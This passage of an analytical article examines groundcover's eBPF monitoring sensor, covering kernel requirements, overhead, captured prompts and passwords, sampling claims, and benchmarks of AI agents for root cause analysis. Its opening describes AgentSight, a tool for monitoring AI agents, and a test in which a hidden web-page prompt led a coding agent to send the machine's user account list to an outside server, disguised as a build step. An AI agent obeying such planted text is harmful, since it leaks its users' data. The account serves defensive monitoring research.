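An AI coding agent does much of its work on its own machine, where it opens files and runs commands. A record of its calls to the model shows the instructions the model returned, but not necessarily what happened next.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool that uses eBPF to observe both an AI agent's conversation with its model and the agent's actions on the system. It reads the conversation through hooks on SSL_read and SSL_write, and uses kernel hooks to record the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. To link the two, it tracks which process started which, so that a command run by a script the agent started still counts as the agent's. It then looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and for file names, addresses or commands that appear in both the response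 and the action. A second language model checks the combined record for anything that looks wrong.

In one test, the researchers told a coding agent to download and build a project. The project's instructions led the agent to a web page, where a hidden prompt made it send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server, disguised as a build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which the second model classified as an attack with high confidence. In another test, AgentSight detected that a research agent was repeating the same failed search. In a third, with six coding agents working together, it showed that some were waiting for others to release files.

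These demonstrations don't establish how reliable the method is. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the second model raises false alarms or misses an attack. But the first test makes a good case for watching from outside the program, since a monitor inside the agent's code might have recorded only a successful build command. groundcover's documentation on AI monitoring covers calls to models but doesn't describe a comparable way to link them to files and commands.

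### Where the sensor can't run

groundcover needs Linux kernel 5.3 or newer, built with a description of its own data structures (called BTF) that allows one compiled eBPF program to work on many versions of the kernel. Most current Linux systems meet both conditions. The documentation is inconsistent about Amazon Linux. groundcover's *Kernel requirements for eBPF sensor* lists all of Amazon's standard images as supported, while the company's comparison guide warns that Amazon Linux 2 machines with kernel 4.14 fail the test.

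On some cloud services, the customer has no machine to install a sensor on. AWS Fargate, for example, runs customers' containers on machines that Amazon manages, and groundcover's *Kubernetes requirements* lists it as unsupported. Google's Cloud Run has the same problem. GKE Autopilot, Google's managed version of Kubernetes, accepts such sensors only from an approved list. The sensor doesn't work on Windows or macOS either. A shop that runs quote on Fargate would have to instrument it the traditional way.

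If the kernel is too old, customers can run the sensor without eBPF. They keep their logs and each machine's processor and memory metrics, but lose the sensor's traces and every metric that depends on them. Recent versions of the sensor can switch to this mode automatically, but only at start-up.

The sensor also needs broad permissions. It runs as a privileged container and can see every process on the machine. groundcover writes in its guide that the sensor holds "what amounts to god mode over every node in the cluster". The verifier limits the harm that a badly written eBPF program can do to the kernel, but it can't determine who should be allowed to read a customer's password. Anyone who took over the sensor could read the plain text of most encrypted traffic on the machine.

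### How much it slows things down

groundcover's *eBPF sensor* advertises "zero effect on your application's latency". This can't be literally true, because an eBPF program runs in the middle of whatever it is observing, and the application has to wait for it. How long it waits depends on the type of hook and how often programs reach it. In a test by the internet company Cloudflare, which groundcover's *Understanding eBPF monitoring performance overhead* reports, an empty program took 15 nanoseconds on a tracepoint, 137 on a kprobe and about 1,670 on a uprobe. Cloudflare ran the test on a virtual machine on a laptop, so the exact numbers will differ elsewhere, but uprobes, which the sensor needs for encrypted traffic, are by far the slowest.

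The hooks use little processor time. If a server handles 3,000 encrypted requests a second and each triggers two uprobes, the uprobes take about 10 milliseconds of processor time per second, or 1% of one core. That adds a few millionths of a second to each request, which is negligible for a language model call that lasts two seconds. Most of the overhead comes from copying and interpreting the data.

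groundcover published its own benchmark in April 2023. Rabinovich (2023), in *Flora*, describes a simple web server, written in Go, that received a steady 3,000 requests a second on a Kubernetes cluster. The engineers measured how much more processor time and memory the server used with each monitoring tool. In a second test, they limited the server to one core and measured how many fewer requests it could handle.

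| Tool | Extra processor time | Extra memory | Requests lost with one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| groundcover's sensor | 9% | 0% | Not published |
| Pixie (another eBPF tool) | 32% | 9% | 12% |
| OpenTelemetry | 59% | 27% | 19% |
| Datadog | 249% | 227% | 71% |

These figures cover the application alone. When the engineers added the sensor's own processor time, groundcover's total was about the same as OpenTelemetry's and Pixie's, though still 73% below Datadog's. groundcover used 74% to 96% less memory than the others. The post gives no latency figures, although the advertisement is about latency. It describes a plain HTTP server, so the test presumably didn't include the cost of reading encrypted traffic. Datadog, OpenTelemetry and the sensor have changed since 2023. groundcover now calls the results "directional rather than definitive" and says that nobody has independently replicated them.

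Independent measurements exist only for other eBPF tools, and they vary enormously. Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with and without AgentSight:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

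Each task ran only three times, and a language model's speed varies between requests, so a one-second difference in code-writing time could be due to chance.

Beyla's measured overhead depends heavily on the method. A thesis at TU Delft, a Dutch university, ran it on a test system for a 5G network and found that it used about 0.15% of a processor core. A February 2026 benchmark, which groundcover also cites, found that Beyla cut a server's throughput by about 24% and lengthened its slower responses (the 95th percentile) from 11.09 to 14.16 milliseconds. The two tests used different workloads and also measured different things. The thesis counted the resources used by Beyla's own processes, but eBPF programs also use the application's processor time, so some of the overhead shows up only in the application. Grafana Labs' *Beyla performance overhead* has the same weakness. It reports that Beyla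 itself used between 0.4% and 2% of a processor in the published scenarios on OpenTelemetry's demo shop, which doesn't rule out a larger slowdown in the shop.

Overhead can be higher under heavier workloads. groundcover cites a paper from CHEOPS 2026, a workshop on storage systems, in which eBPF tracing added up to 41% overhead when many programs read and wrote small pieces of data at once. In another paper, from the 2025 networking conference CoNEXT, an eBPF program handling network traffic raised the median response time of an untraced server on the same machine by 45%. Neither case resembles a web shop with a monitoring sensor, but a customer with a very busy database or network has reason to test the sensor before installing it everywhere. Since version 5.1, the Linux kernel has been able to record how often each eBPF program runs and how long it takes. Those measurements leave out the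 work of the sensor's ordinary process, so customers should also compare the application's speed with and without the sensor.

eBPF tracing may also crash some programs, although groundcover's documentation says that it can't affect the monitored services "in any significant way". To attach a uprobe, the kernel writes an instruction into the running program's memory. The database ClickHouse checks at start-up that nobody has altered its code, and OpenTelemetry warns that ClickHouse may crash when OBI is running on the same machine. Switching off the check prevents this. Other tools that attach uprobes to ClickHouse could cause the same crash.

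### Passwords and prompts in the data

Because the sensor reads messages before encryption, groundcover's traces include all headers and the complete bodies of requests and responses, though the system may cut off very large ones. For the shop, that could include home addresses, customers' passwords, and the session cookies that keep them logged in. The documentation gives searching for the word "password" as an example of how engineers can use the data. Prompts are at least as revealing, since customers tell a support assistant all sorts of things, and each new call typically repeats the conversation so far.

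groundcover records prompts and answers in full by default. The OpenTelemetry conventions make this opt-in and warn that the text is likely to contain personal information. New Relic, a rival, is more cautious still. According to New Relic's *eBPF AI monitoring*, the whole feature is off until a customer enables it, and then records only facts such as the model, delay and token count unless the customer flips a second switch. groundcover's default is more convenient for debugging, and its bring-your-own-cloud design keeps the stored text in the customer's account. But it leaves the shop with a new database of private conversations that any engineer with access to the traces may be able to read.

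Customers have three main ways to limit this:

| Control | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Masking by field name | The contents of fields that the customer lists | Private data in any other field |
| Metadata-only mode | Prompts and answers | Arguments of tool calls, error messages that repeat the input, calls to AI providers that groundcover doesn't recognise |
| Dropping AI calls | Every AI call that groundcover recognises | Calls to other providers, unless the customer adds their addresses |

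A customer who copied groundcover's sample settings for masking prompts would still store an assistant's standing instructions to Anthropic's models unmasked. The sample covers the fields "messages", "inputText" and "prompt", but Anthropic's interface puts those instructions in a separate field called "system".

groundcover's *Privacy Controls* describes the metadata-only mode as "best-effort" and the third option as a hard guarantee. The guarantee applies to AI calls alone. When the customer asked about an order, the question first travelled from the browser to the assistant as an ordinary web request, and the answer went back the same way. The assistant's database query returned the order's details. The rule that drops AI calls leaves both of these records untouched, so the shop would need to mask them separately. New rules also don't apply to data that is already in storage.

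On the same page, groundcover promises that it sends no AI data to external services. This is no longer true if a customer turns on Semantic Intelligence, an optional feature that works out what users asked for and whether they got it. The feature sends the text of conversations to the customer's default AI provider, so a shop that used it would be sending its customers' conversations to a language model a second time for evaluation.

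## Does groundcover store everything its sensor sees?

The sensor examines every request it can read, but groundcover stores only some of them by default. In its funding announcement, groundcover (2026) promised to store telemetry "with zero sampling or cardinality limits". But in its documentation as of November 2026, groundcover writes that it uses "smart sampling" to keep "a fraction of the traces" from the sensor, and that one component controls the final cardinality of the metrics.

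This design is sensible, but a customer who takes the announcement literally may look for a request that the sensor discarded.

### How the sensor chooses

With head sampling, a tracing system decides whether to keep a trace when the request starts; with tail sampling, it decides when the request ends. According to OpenTelemetry, the most common form of head sampling calculates the decision from the trace's identifier, so every service reaches the same decision and no trace is missing spans.

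Tail sampling can follow finer rules, such as keeping extra traffic from a newly released service, but engineers have to revise the rules as their systems change. A tail sampler that can't keep up with the traffic may have to switch to a cruder method. Some systems with very heavy traffic use head sampling to reduce the volume and then tail sampling to choose from what is left.

groundcover's sensor also waits for the outcome, but it judges one call at a time, on the machine where it recorded the call. It keeps:

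- requests that returned an error
- requests that were unusually slow or fast for the resource they asked for
- some normal requests, as a baseline.

This avoids the large group of machines that tail sampling can need, but the sensor evaluates each call separately rather than the order as a whole. In the slow order, every service was waiting for quote, so all three calls were slow and the sensor would probably keep them all. If quote instead returns an error and shipping immediately uses a standard delivery price, the sensor keeps the failed call to quote but may drop the calls to checkout and shipping because they look normal. The engineer then knows that quote failed but may not know which order it affected. A tail sampler with a rule for errors would have kept the whole trace.

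### Exact counts from a few traces

groundcover's metrics don't depend on which traces it keeps. Suppose a service handles 2,000 successful requests and 20 failed ones in a second. To report the traffic, the error rate and the average delay, the sensor needs only the number of requests, the number of errors and the total time they took. It can add each request to those totals as it finishes and then forget it. The average is exact whether the sensor stores one trace or 2,000. groundcover's *Application Metrics* confirms that the company calculates most of its metrics on the node, from all the requests.

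Medians and other percentiles are harder to compute, because an exact median requires keeping every timing. Monitoring systems usually estimate them from a compact summary instead. An estimate based on all the traffic still includes slow periods that a sample could miss.

The stored traces overrepresent failures. If the sensor keeps all 20 failures and 100 of the successes, failures make up 17% of the stored traces but only 1% of the traffic. In *What Is Sampling in Observability and Why It's a Problem*, a guide on groundcover's blog, Churilo (2026) warns that many dashboards contain this error without their owners knowing. groundcover's customers can make the same mistake because the product lets them base an alert on either traces or metrics.

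### What the rate limit does

Customers can also cap the number of traces the sensor produces. The example in groundcover's *Controlling the eBPF sampling mechanism* allows 10 traces per tenth of a second, or 100 a second. At that limit, a sensor that handles 2,000 ordinary requests a second can keep at most 5% of them, or 8.6 million out of 173 million a day. If all 2,000 requests arrived in a burst within the same tenth of a second, the sensor would keep 10, or 0.5%.

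groundcover doesn't publish the default value of this setting, or the share of normal requests that the sensor keeps when the cap isn't reached. The 5% therefore illustrates how the setting works and may be far from what a typical customer gets.

It is also unclear whether the cap applies to each sensor or to the whole installation. The setting's name includes "global", but customers apply it to the sensor, and each node runs its own sensor, so a cap per node seems more likely. With a cap per node, if the 2,000 requests a second were spread evenly over 20 nodes, each sensor would handle 100 a second and the cap wouldn't remove any.

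Traces "marked as issues" are exempt from the cap. The documentation doesn't define the term. Errors presumably qualify, but slow requests may not. If they don't, the cap would apply to the shop's 50 slow calls a second to quote along with 950 normal ones. Keeping 100 of these at random would retain about five slow calls a second, which is still plenty to identify quote as the cause.

### The failure that looks like a success

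Rare faults are harder to catch, but when they produce errors, groundcover's method is much better at catching them than random sampling. If the customer whose five orders all went wrong had seen them fail with errors, groundcover's rules would have kept the failed calls from all five. A random 1% sample would have had only about a 5% chance of including even one of the orders.

Now suppose all five orders went through, but quote returned the wrong delivery price each time. Every call returned a success code at normal speed, so the sensor treated them as normal requests. If it keeps 5% of normal requests, the chance that it kept any of the five calls to quote is about 23%. Searches of request and response bodies cover only stored traces, so an engineer who searched for the wrong price would probably find nothing and might conclude that quote never sent it.

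The logs could help, because groundcover collects them separately from traces and the demo shop's checkout service logs the shipping cost of each order. They would show that the price was wrong, but not what the shipping service had requested from the quote service, so the engineer still wouldn't know which of the two was at fault. The engineer would also have to check them quickly, because in early 2026 groundcover deleted logs after three days unless the customer chose a longer period.

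groundcover's executives and staff understand this problem well when they discuss AI or other companies' tools. In TFiR's *Sampling Telemetry Breaks AI Observability*, Azulay points out that a response with the success code "200 OK" can still be wrong. Churilo objects that a tail sampler can only apply rules that somebody thought of in advance, so it discards unfamiliar kinds of failure. Both points apply equally to the rules that groundcover uses for ordinary requests.

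Churilo overstates the risk that sampling will miss common faults. Churilo claims in the guide that if a fault affects 0.5% of requests, a 1% sample has "a reasonable chance" of never including it. In a service with 1,000 requests a second, that sample would include the fault about 4,300 times a day.

### Keeping every trace

Customers can override the rules, which groundcover calls "force sampling". (Here "sampled" means kept.) They can do this in three ways:

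| Method | What the sensor then keeps | Catch |
|---|---|---|
| A header on the request | That request | Works only for HTTP and gRPC, a protocol for calls between services |
| A label on a pod, Kubernetes' unit for one running copy of a service | All the pod's traces | A replacement pod needs the label too |
| A label on a namespace, a named group of pods | All traces from the group, including pods added later | Noisy pods need a label to opt out |

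The header is the most precise, but its presence alone triggers the override, so a developer who sets it to "false" still forces storage. It also applies only to requests that carry it. If frontend adds the header to an order, each downstream service has to pass it on, which means changing code.

The namespace label is the easiest to use because it takes effect without restarting anything. None of these methods brings back old data. An engineer who hears about the five wrong prices on Tuesday can make sure to record Wednesday's orders but can't recover Monday's. Namespaces and services that the customer has excluded from tracing also stay excluded.

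Storing every trace can take up a lot of space. At two kilobytes per trace (a made-up figure, since the size depends on what the requests contain), the shop would store about 17 gigabytes a day if it kept 100 traces a second, and about 346 gigabytes if it kept all 2,000. The extra storage would add to the shop's cloud bill and leave its database with more to search. Forcing storage for quote and shipping alone, perhaps for a week after a complaint, would often be better.

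### Cardinality

groundcover also limits the cardinality of the metrics that its sensor produces. The web address of each order might end in a different number, such as /orders/48213. If the sensor used full addresses as labels, a million orders could create a million separate series. It groups them under a pattern such as /orders/* instead. The standard labels include the service, region and response code, but not the customer, so these metrics can show that quote is slow in one region but not whose orders are affected.

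Kubernetes adds to the problem by constantly replacing pods. Each pod's name is a label, so every replacement starts new series. The component that combines metrics from the sensors also manages what groundcover calls "series aging", which presumably retires the old ones. This is all good practice. groundcover's guide to cardinality lists container IDs among the labels that cause problems.

The promise of no cardinality limits makes more sense for metrics that customers define themselves. groundcover doesn't charge by the series, so the shop could add the customer label from the earlier example and create up to six million series without increasing its groundcover bill. The shop's own database would still need enough memory and disk space to hold them.

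### Could the claim still be true?

"Zero sampling or cardinality limits" is a claim that groundcover does not sample, though the wording could also mean that it sets no limits on sampling. Azulay removed the ambiguity in a post on the same day, promising "zero sampling and no cardinality limits". Churilo had written "No discarded traces" in April, which is just as definite.

The claim does hold for some of the data. The sensor examines every request it can read, so "unsampled" fairly describes how it captures traffic and calculates metrics. groundcover also stores every AI call by default because it considers these calls valuable and relatively few. This default applies only to providers it recognises, so calls to Google's Gemini presumably follow the ordinary rules.

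Honeycomb, a rival, takes a similar approach to AI calls. It tells customers how to keep all their generative AI traces while sampling everything else, and notes that they already pay a model provider for each call. Honeycomb's rule keeps the whole trace if any part of it involves AI, whereas groundcover's promise covers only the AI calls. groundcover's sensor might therefore keep both of the support assistant's calls to Anthropic and drop the database query between them. The loss would be small here because the second call includes the row that the query returned.

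It is less certain whether groundcover stores all traces from OpenTelemetry and other outside tools. In early 2026, groundcover promised to store these in full. By November, it had written that "various mechanisms" control their sampling, and it advises customers to set up sampling.

The most generous reading is that the claim is about price. groundcover's fee gives customers no reason to discard data, and those who want every trace can label every namespace. Azulay said roughly this in February, in Techzine's *Groundcover CEO exposes the hard truths in observability*: "Sampling still exists, but it's an engineering decision rather than a billing workaround." His description of the product is accurate, and the July announcement would have been too if it had said the same.

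A month after that interview, groundcover founding engineer Zohari (2026) argued in *The AI Tidal Wave Your Observability Stack Wasn’t Built For* for choosing which AI traces to keep by the quality and correctness of the answers. Zohari wanted better sampling and didn't call for an end to it.

Azulay also says in the post that b.well, the healthcare customer, now samples "nothing". That may be literally true if b.well forces groundcover to store everything. It may also mean only that b.well's engineers no longer set a sampling rate, while the sensor still applies its own rules.

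### What Azulay said in 2023

In a March 2023 conference talk explaining groundcover's design and the reasons for it, Azulay (2023) complained that companies store "huge amounts of irrelevant data" and asked why anyone should store every span just to calculate a median. In his example of a service with 10,000 successful requests and one failure, he wanted the full request and response for the failure but only a few examples of the successes. On one slide, he suggested keeping 1% of normal traffic (Conf42, *Cloud-Native Observability*, 2023).

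In the talk, Azulay criticised random sampling because it can miss a bug that occurs once in 10,000 requests. He proposed choosing samples more carefully and recording extra facts about slow requests, such as how busy the machine was at the time.

In July 2026 he took a much harder line, writing that the industry had taught engineers to see throwing away most of their data as discipline, and that "It was never discipline." AI may have given him a good reason to change his mind. A person gains little from 10,000 records of successful requests, but an AI agent can read far more of them than a person can. The next section examines whether it needs to.

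The product has changed less than groundcover's message. The sampling rules in the November 2026 documentation closely resemble those in the 2023 talk. An October 2024 version of the settings page, *Controlling the sampling mechanism*, already included the rate limit and ways to override it. If groundcover now thinks discarding normal requests is a mistake, it could store them all by default, as it already does with AI calls.

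## Can AI agents diagnose and fix production failures?

Root cause analysis means finding the fault that caused a failure, not just its symptoms. In the slow order, all four services were slow, but only the quote service was at fault. groundcover sells AI agents that do this work. Researchers have tested similar agents on staged failures, and the best now identify the faulty component almost nine times in ten. However, they get more help than an engineer would in a real outage. The evidence that agents need complete telemetry to find the fault is much weaker.

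### From a chat window to a team of agents

groundcover launched its agent on 24 March 2026 under the name AI Mode. (The copy of the press release on the company's website, groundcover (2025), has the wrong year on it. Business Wire carried the same text in 2026.) By 20 April the company was calling it Agent Mode, the name that appears in a blog post by Roberts (2026), *Agent Mode Vertex AI*.

An engineer asks a question in plain English, such as why the checkout service is returning errors. According to groundcover's *Agent Mode*, the agent then queries logs, traces, metrics and Kubernetes events, and reports what it found and what probably caused the problem. It can also look up past alerts and the current state of each pod. It uses one query language, gcQL, for all of these, and engineers can open and rerun every query to check the data behind an answer.

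The agent also drafts dashboards and alerts, and writes rules for discarding logs. The documentation gives the example of a rule that drops logs from health checks, the automatic requests that test whether a service is running. Dropping these logs is sensible, but it is somewhat inconsistent with the company's advertising about complete data.

In October 2026, groundcover opened its agent to other companies' coding agents. A coding agent can read a program and work out what it should do, but usually can't see what happened after the program went live. *Groundcover lets Claude and Codex hand production investigations to its own agent* (Riley, 2026) describes two ways to close that gap. If Claude Code needs quote's logs from 14:05, it can fetch them directly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If it has only a vague complaint that checkout is slow, it can hand the problem to groundcover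 as an "Agent Task". groundcover returns a job number at once, investigates in the background, and later sends a root cause analysis or a draft dashboard.

The second route also sends less data to the company that runs the coding agent's model, because a finished analysis contains only the conclusion and the evidence it quotes. groundcover still labels its MCP server a "work in progress".

### One incident, from alert to conclusion

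The third product, Agent Investigations, came out on 19 November. When a large system fails, several engineers may each use their own agent to investigate, and the findings end up in private chats. Agent Investigations gives the engineers and their agents one shared workspace. *Groundcover launches Agent Investigations, a shared workspace for AI agents and engineers* (Riley, 2026) describes how it works.

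Suppose the shop has a monitor, a rule that raises an alert when checkout takes more than two seconds. At 14:05 the alert opens, and groundcover starts an investigation without waiting for anyone to ask. An agent called the Investigator draws up a set of questions and hypotheses and tests each against the stored telemetry. A second agent, the Moderator, reviews every proposed conclusion. It sends back any claim that lacks supporting findings, and it is the only agent that can close a hypothesis. For the slow order, the work might go like this (the hypotheses and findings are made up):

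| Hypothesis | What the Investigator finds | What the Moderator does |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping is at fault | Shipping's calls take 3.7 seconds | Sends it back, since shipping may only be waiting for another service |
| Quote's machine has run out of memory | Memory use on that machine hasn't changed | Closes it as refuted |
| Quote can't reach an outside price list | Quote's logs show timeouts from 14:05 and none before | Closes it as supported |

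The results appear in the Slack thread where the alert arrived. Replies there become part of the investigation, so an engineer who remembers that the price list moved to a new address that afternoon can mention it. Outside agents such as Claude Code can read the same findings and add their own.

The design addresses a weakness of AI agents, which can produce a plausible explanation before checking it. But the Moderator can judge only the hypotheses it receives. If the Investigator never considers the price list, the Moderator can't approve that explanation. Evidence can also fit a wrong explanation well. groundcover doesn't appear to have published accuracy figures for either agent, so research on other agents is the best guide to how well these two are likely to perform.

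### How often do language models find the cause?

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful test so far, using 90 failures collected from eight public datasets. For each failure, the agent received telemetry from during the failure and from a normal period just before it, and a list of every service, pod and machine that could be at fault. It had to rank up to five suspects, and the main score is the share of cases in which its first choice was right. A random guess would be right about 3% of the time in a typical case.

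The researchers tried three simple setups. In the first, a program gathered the measurements that had changed and summaries of the logs and traces, then sent them to the model in a single message. In the second, the model wrote its own database queries. In the third, the model worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and wrote its own analysis programs.

| Model | Single message | Database queries | Codex |
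|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60% | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60% | 71% | Not run |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 58% | 64% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76% | 79% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82% | Not run | 87% |

GPT-6.1 Sol, given extra time to reason, had the highest score in any run, at 88.9%. The best method without a language model, a statistical test for unusual measurements, scored 38.9%.

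Stronger models were also more consistent. Bi and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna with Codex three times on the same 90 cases, and it scored 62%, 69% and 76%. With Codex or database queries, Luna solved about a third of the cases on some attempts but not others. For Sol, the share was 7% to 8%. A customer that runs a cheap model should probably ask it the same question more than once.

These models are recent but not the best available. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the researchers couldn't afford to test Anthropic's larger Claude models. Better models may raise the scores further, but Sol and Astra did equally well with Codex, so a stronger model may not solve the remaining cases.

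The cases were easier than real outages. Each involved a single fault at a known time. The researchers also excluded cases in which the period before the failure wasn't clean, or in which neither a language model nor an automatic check could find any sign of the fault in the data. Real outages can involve two faults at once, and the log needed to diagnose them may not exist.

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets a task closer to what groundcover's agent does. The agent starts with a user's description of the problem and must choose which tools to use and what to inspect with them. If payments are failing, for example, it has to look up which services the payment service depends on, pick the order service from the list, and read that service's logs to find that its database has stopped accepting changes. The test has 754 failures of 57 kinds on two model applications, a shop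 and a train-ticket system. To score, the agent must name both the faulty component and the type of fault.

Eleven models averaged 59% on the shop and 49% on the ticket system, and the best scores were 78% and 68%. Performance and code faults were particularly hard. Some of the models are now old. GPT-5, whose results Wang and colleagues discuss most closely, is a series behind OpenAI's current models.

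Scores on OpenRCA, an older benchmark, look far worse. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on it. Some questions require the component, the reason and the time the fault began, to within a minute, and an answer gets full marks only if every requested part is right. On one group of failures, their system got full marks 14% of the time when it followed a fixed five-step procedure and had no extra rules for telling faults apart. The stricter marking explains part of the gap with Bi and colleagues' scores, and the older model probably explains some of the rest.

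### What the agents get wrong

Gopal and Krishnan found that OpenRCA's own agent often failed to look at all the files and tended to settle on the first unusual measurement it saw. They add that Kim and colleagues, who ran the whole benchmark on five models, observed the same main errors in both weak and strong models.

A related error is to blame the service that reports the errors. Bi and colleagues follow one example through several agents, using a version of the same OpenTelemetry demo shop as the slow order. A wrong Kubernetes setting stopped requests from reaching any running copy of the inventory service. Inventory reported no errors because it had stopped receiving requests, but the cart service, which depends on it, reported many. Log lines showing refused connections from cart to inventory rose from 43 before the fault to 609 during it.

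All three simple set-ups named inventory as the root cause, even with GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model in the study by the researchers' index. The set-up with database queries started from cart's errors, found the refused connections in the logs, and confirmed that inventory's traffic had fallen from about 1,450 requests a minute to none. Two agents from earlier research named cart instead. One followed a fixed procedure that did not include reading the logs, and its built-in judge accepted cart as the root cause in the first round. The other followed the failing calls from service to service but stopped before it reached inventory.

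The same pattern held across the 90 cases. Five published agents, whose designers had fixed part of the investigation in advance, averaged between 16% and 53% on the three cheaper models, while the simple set-ups averaged 65% to 77%. Bi and colleagues note that they didn't remove the fixed steps from any one agent to see whether it improved. Gopal and Krishnan ran a test of that kind, deleting the five-step procedure from the model's instructions and changing nothing else. The number of failures solved rose from 11 to 22, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

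Knowledge about the system helped much more reliably. When Gopal and Krishnan gave the model rules about which measurements indicate which fault, derived from earlier failures on a similar system, the share of full marks rose from 14% to 36%. In *TraceBench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated measurements, accuracy fell by 20 to 32 percentage points when the researchers removed background information about the system. In three out of four cases, the agents also used more tokens, perhaps to make up for the missing information.

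groundcover lets customers write "skills" that teach Agent Mode their own procedures and working knowledge. On this evidence, the shop should use them mainly for facts, such as that shipping always waits for quote or that quote depends on an outside price list. A long list of compulsory steps could do harm if the next failure doesn't fit it.

An agent can give the right answer after an incomplete investigation, and an engineer reading that answer can't tell it from a lucky guess. In Cloud-OpsBench, GPT-5 answered correctly without collecting all the supporting evidence in 33% of cases on the shop and 29% on the ticket system. It sometimes didn't trace the failure to the service that caused it, or skipped the checks that would have confirmed the cause.

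groundcover's Moderator is aimed at exactly this problem. There is some support for the idea in *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), in which an agent had to get software-analysis tools working. Its success rate fell when the researchers removed a second model that checked whether the job was really done. But the judge that approved cart shows that a checker can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues also found that different agent designs built on the same model, GLM-5.1, had similar accuracy but differed a lot in how much evidence they collected and how many tokens they used. The Moderator may therefore make groundcover's answers easier to trust without making many more of them correct.

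### Do agents need complete telemetry?

groundcover says they do. An agent needs deep evidence to investigate accurately, the company argued at the October launch, and its product page puts it more bluntly: ["An AI agent is only as good as the data it can see."]() A June 2026 release from groundcover (2026) adds that Agent Mode works on "full telemetry" instead of a "sampled slice", although by default the sensor itself stores only some normal requests. Yet the product page opens with the opposite worry, ["The more data you have, the harder it is to find what matters."]()

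Both statements from groundcover are reasonable, and an experiment could test them against each other by giving the same agent the same failures twice, once with every trace and log and once with a sample. No such experiment appears to exist. It needn't be expensive, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Codex cost about five cents a case in the study by Bi and colleagues, or $4.50 for all 90. The researchers would have to put back the cases in which the evidence was missing, because complete data ought to help most with those.

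Several experiments come close, including some that removed whole kinds of data. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) withheld metrics, logs and traces in turn. Without metrics, the models were much worse at locating the fault, and without logs they were worse at naming its type. Without traces they usually did better, by up to 0.28 on one measure of accuracy, because traces produced so many alerts that they obscured rarer, more important signals. *MicroRCA-Agent* (2025) found a similar pattern. Its agent scored 42.78 points with metrics alone, 31.09 with traces alone and 23.59 with logs alone, and the best combination was logs with metrics.

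By contrast, *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026) reports that removing any one kind of data made its system worse at noticing failures. Many failures showed up in only one kind of data, so a system without it would miss them. Noticing a failure is a different task from explaining it, which may account for some of the disagreement. Bi and colleagues found that cases with all four kinds of data were the hardest for the simple set-ups, but those cases came from only two datasets and may have involved harder failures.

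Other experiments changed how much the model had to read. The agent that set up software-analysis tools succeeded on 89% of its tasks when a program condensed the logs first, and on 51% when it received them raw. The researchers ran each version only once, on 35 tasks, but a 38-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The model they used, DeepSeek-V3.2, is now well out of date.

groundcover's customers needn't store less because of this, since a model has trouble with the data it reads, and an agent that writes database queries reads very little of what is stored. Some cases in the study by Bi and colleagues had more than five million rows of telemetry, yet the models could search them with a few dozen queries or fewer. Agent Mode also does much of its processing in the database, so a customer could keep every trace and send only a handful to the model.

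Companies that can't afford to keep every trace can still gain a lot by choosing well which ones to keep. *Gleaner* (2026) describes a sampler that favours unusual and rare traces. When it and its rivals each kept 1% of the traces, root cause analysis was 42% to 107% more accurate with Gleaner's selection than with the next best. For example, if the next best selection led to the right answer in 30% of cases, Gleaner's would do so in roughly 43% to 62%.

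*Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) makes the best case for keeping normal traces as well. An engineer often finds the cause of a slow request by comparing it with a similar fast one, which many samplers throw away. groundcover's sensor keeps some normal requests for this purpose. It is unknown how many an agent needs, but comparing a slow request with 20 fast ones is probably about as useful as comparing it with 20,000.

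In *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026), researchers randomly discarded events from several data sources and then tried to reconstruct the attacks. Other sources could often fill the gaps if the identifiers linking them survived. When every source lacked a phase of the attack, more data of the same kinds couldn't recover it.

These results favour broad coverage over complete storage. In the inventory service failure, the agent that never opened the logs got the wrong answer, and ten times as many traces would not have changed it. groundcover's default rules would probably have preserved what the successful agents used, because the company counts every request and collects logs separately. That the sensor can monitor services nobody remembered to instrument is therefore a better argument for groundcover's agents than "zero sampling".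 The main exception is a failure that looks like a success, such as the five orders with the wrong delivery price, where the only useful trace may be one that seemed normal at the time.

### How much time do they save?

groundcover promises that engineers who connect their agents to its data can "solve issues in minutes", and wrote in June that small teams can operate "at many times their size". Its product page mentions a customer that had spent weeks drawing up a map of its services for an AI agent, a job that groundcover does automatically. These are a vendor's accounts of its own product, with no measurements of how long incidents lasted before and after.

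Researchers have measured only how long the diagnosis takes, not how long an engineer then needs to check the answer and repair the fault. GPT-6.1 Sol took 45 seconds per case with database queries, at 86% accuracy, and 277 seconds in the most accurate run with Codex.

The time an agent saves depends on how often it is wrong and how quickly engineers notice. Suppose an engineer takes 40 minutes to find a cause unaided and five minutes to check an agent's answer, and starts afresh whenever the answer is wrong. If the agent is right 87% of the time, the average falls to about 10 minutes. At 50% accuracy, it falls to 25. But if each wrong answer is convincing enough that it first leads to an hour of misguided repairs, the average with the 50% agent rises to 55 minutes, which is worse than having no agent. Apart from the 87%, these figures are made up. A customer that wants to know what Agent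 Mode is worth should therefore record its wrong answers as well as its quick ones.

### From a diagnosis to a code change

Since June 2026, Agent Mode has been able to act through other tools, including GitHub, Slack, the task tracker Linear and the coding agent Cursor. In an example from groundcover, the agent traces a delay to a port number in the code that conflicts with the Kubernetes settings, then prompts Cursor to push the fix in the same conversation.

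The company documents several limits on this:

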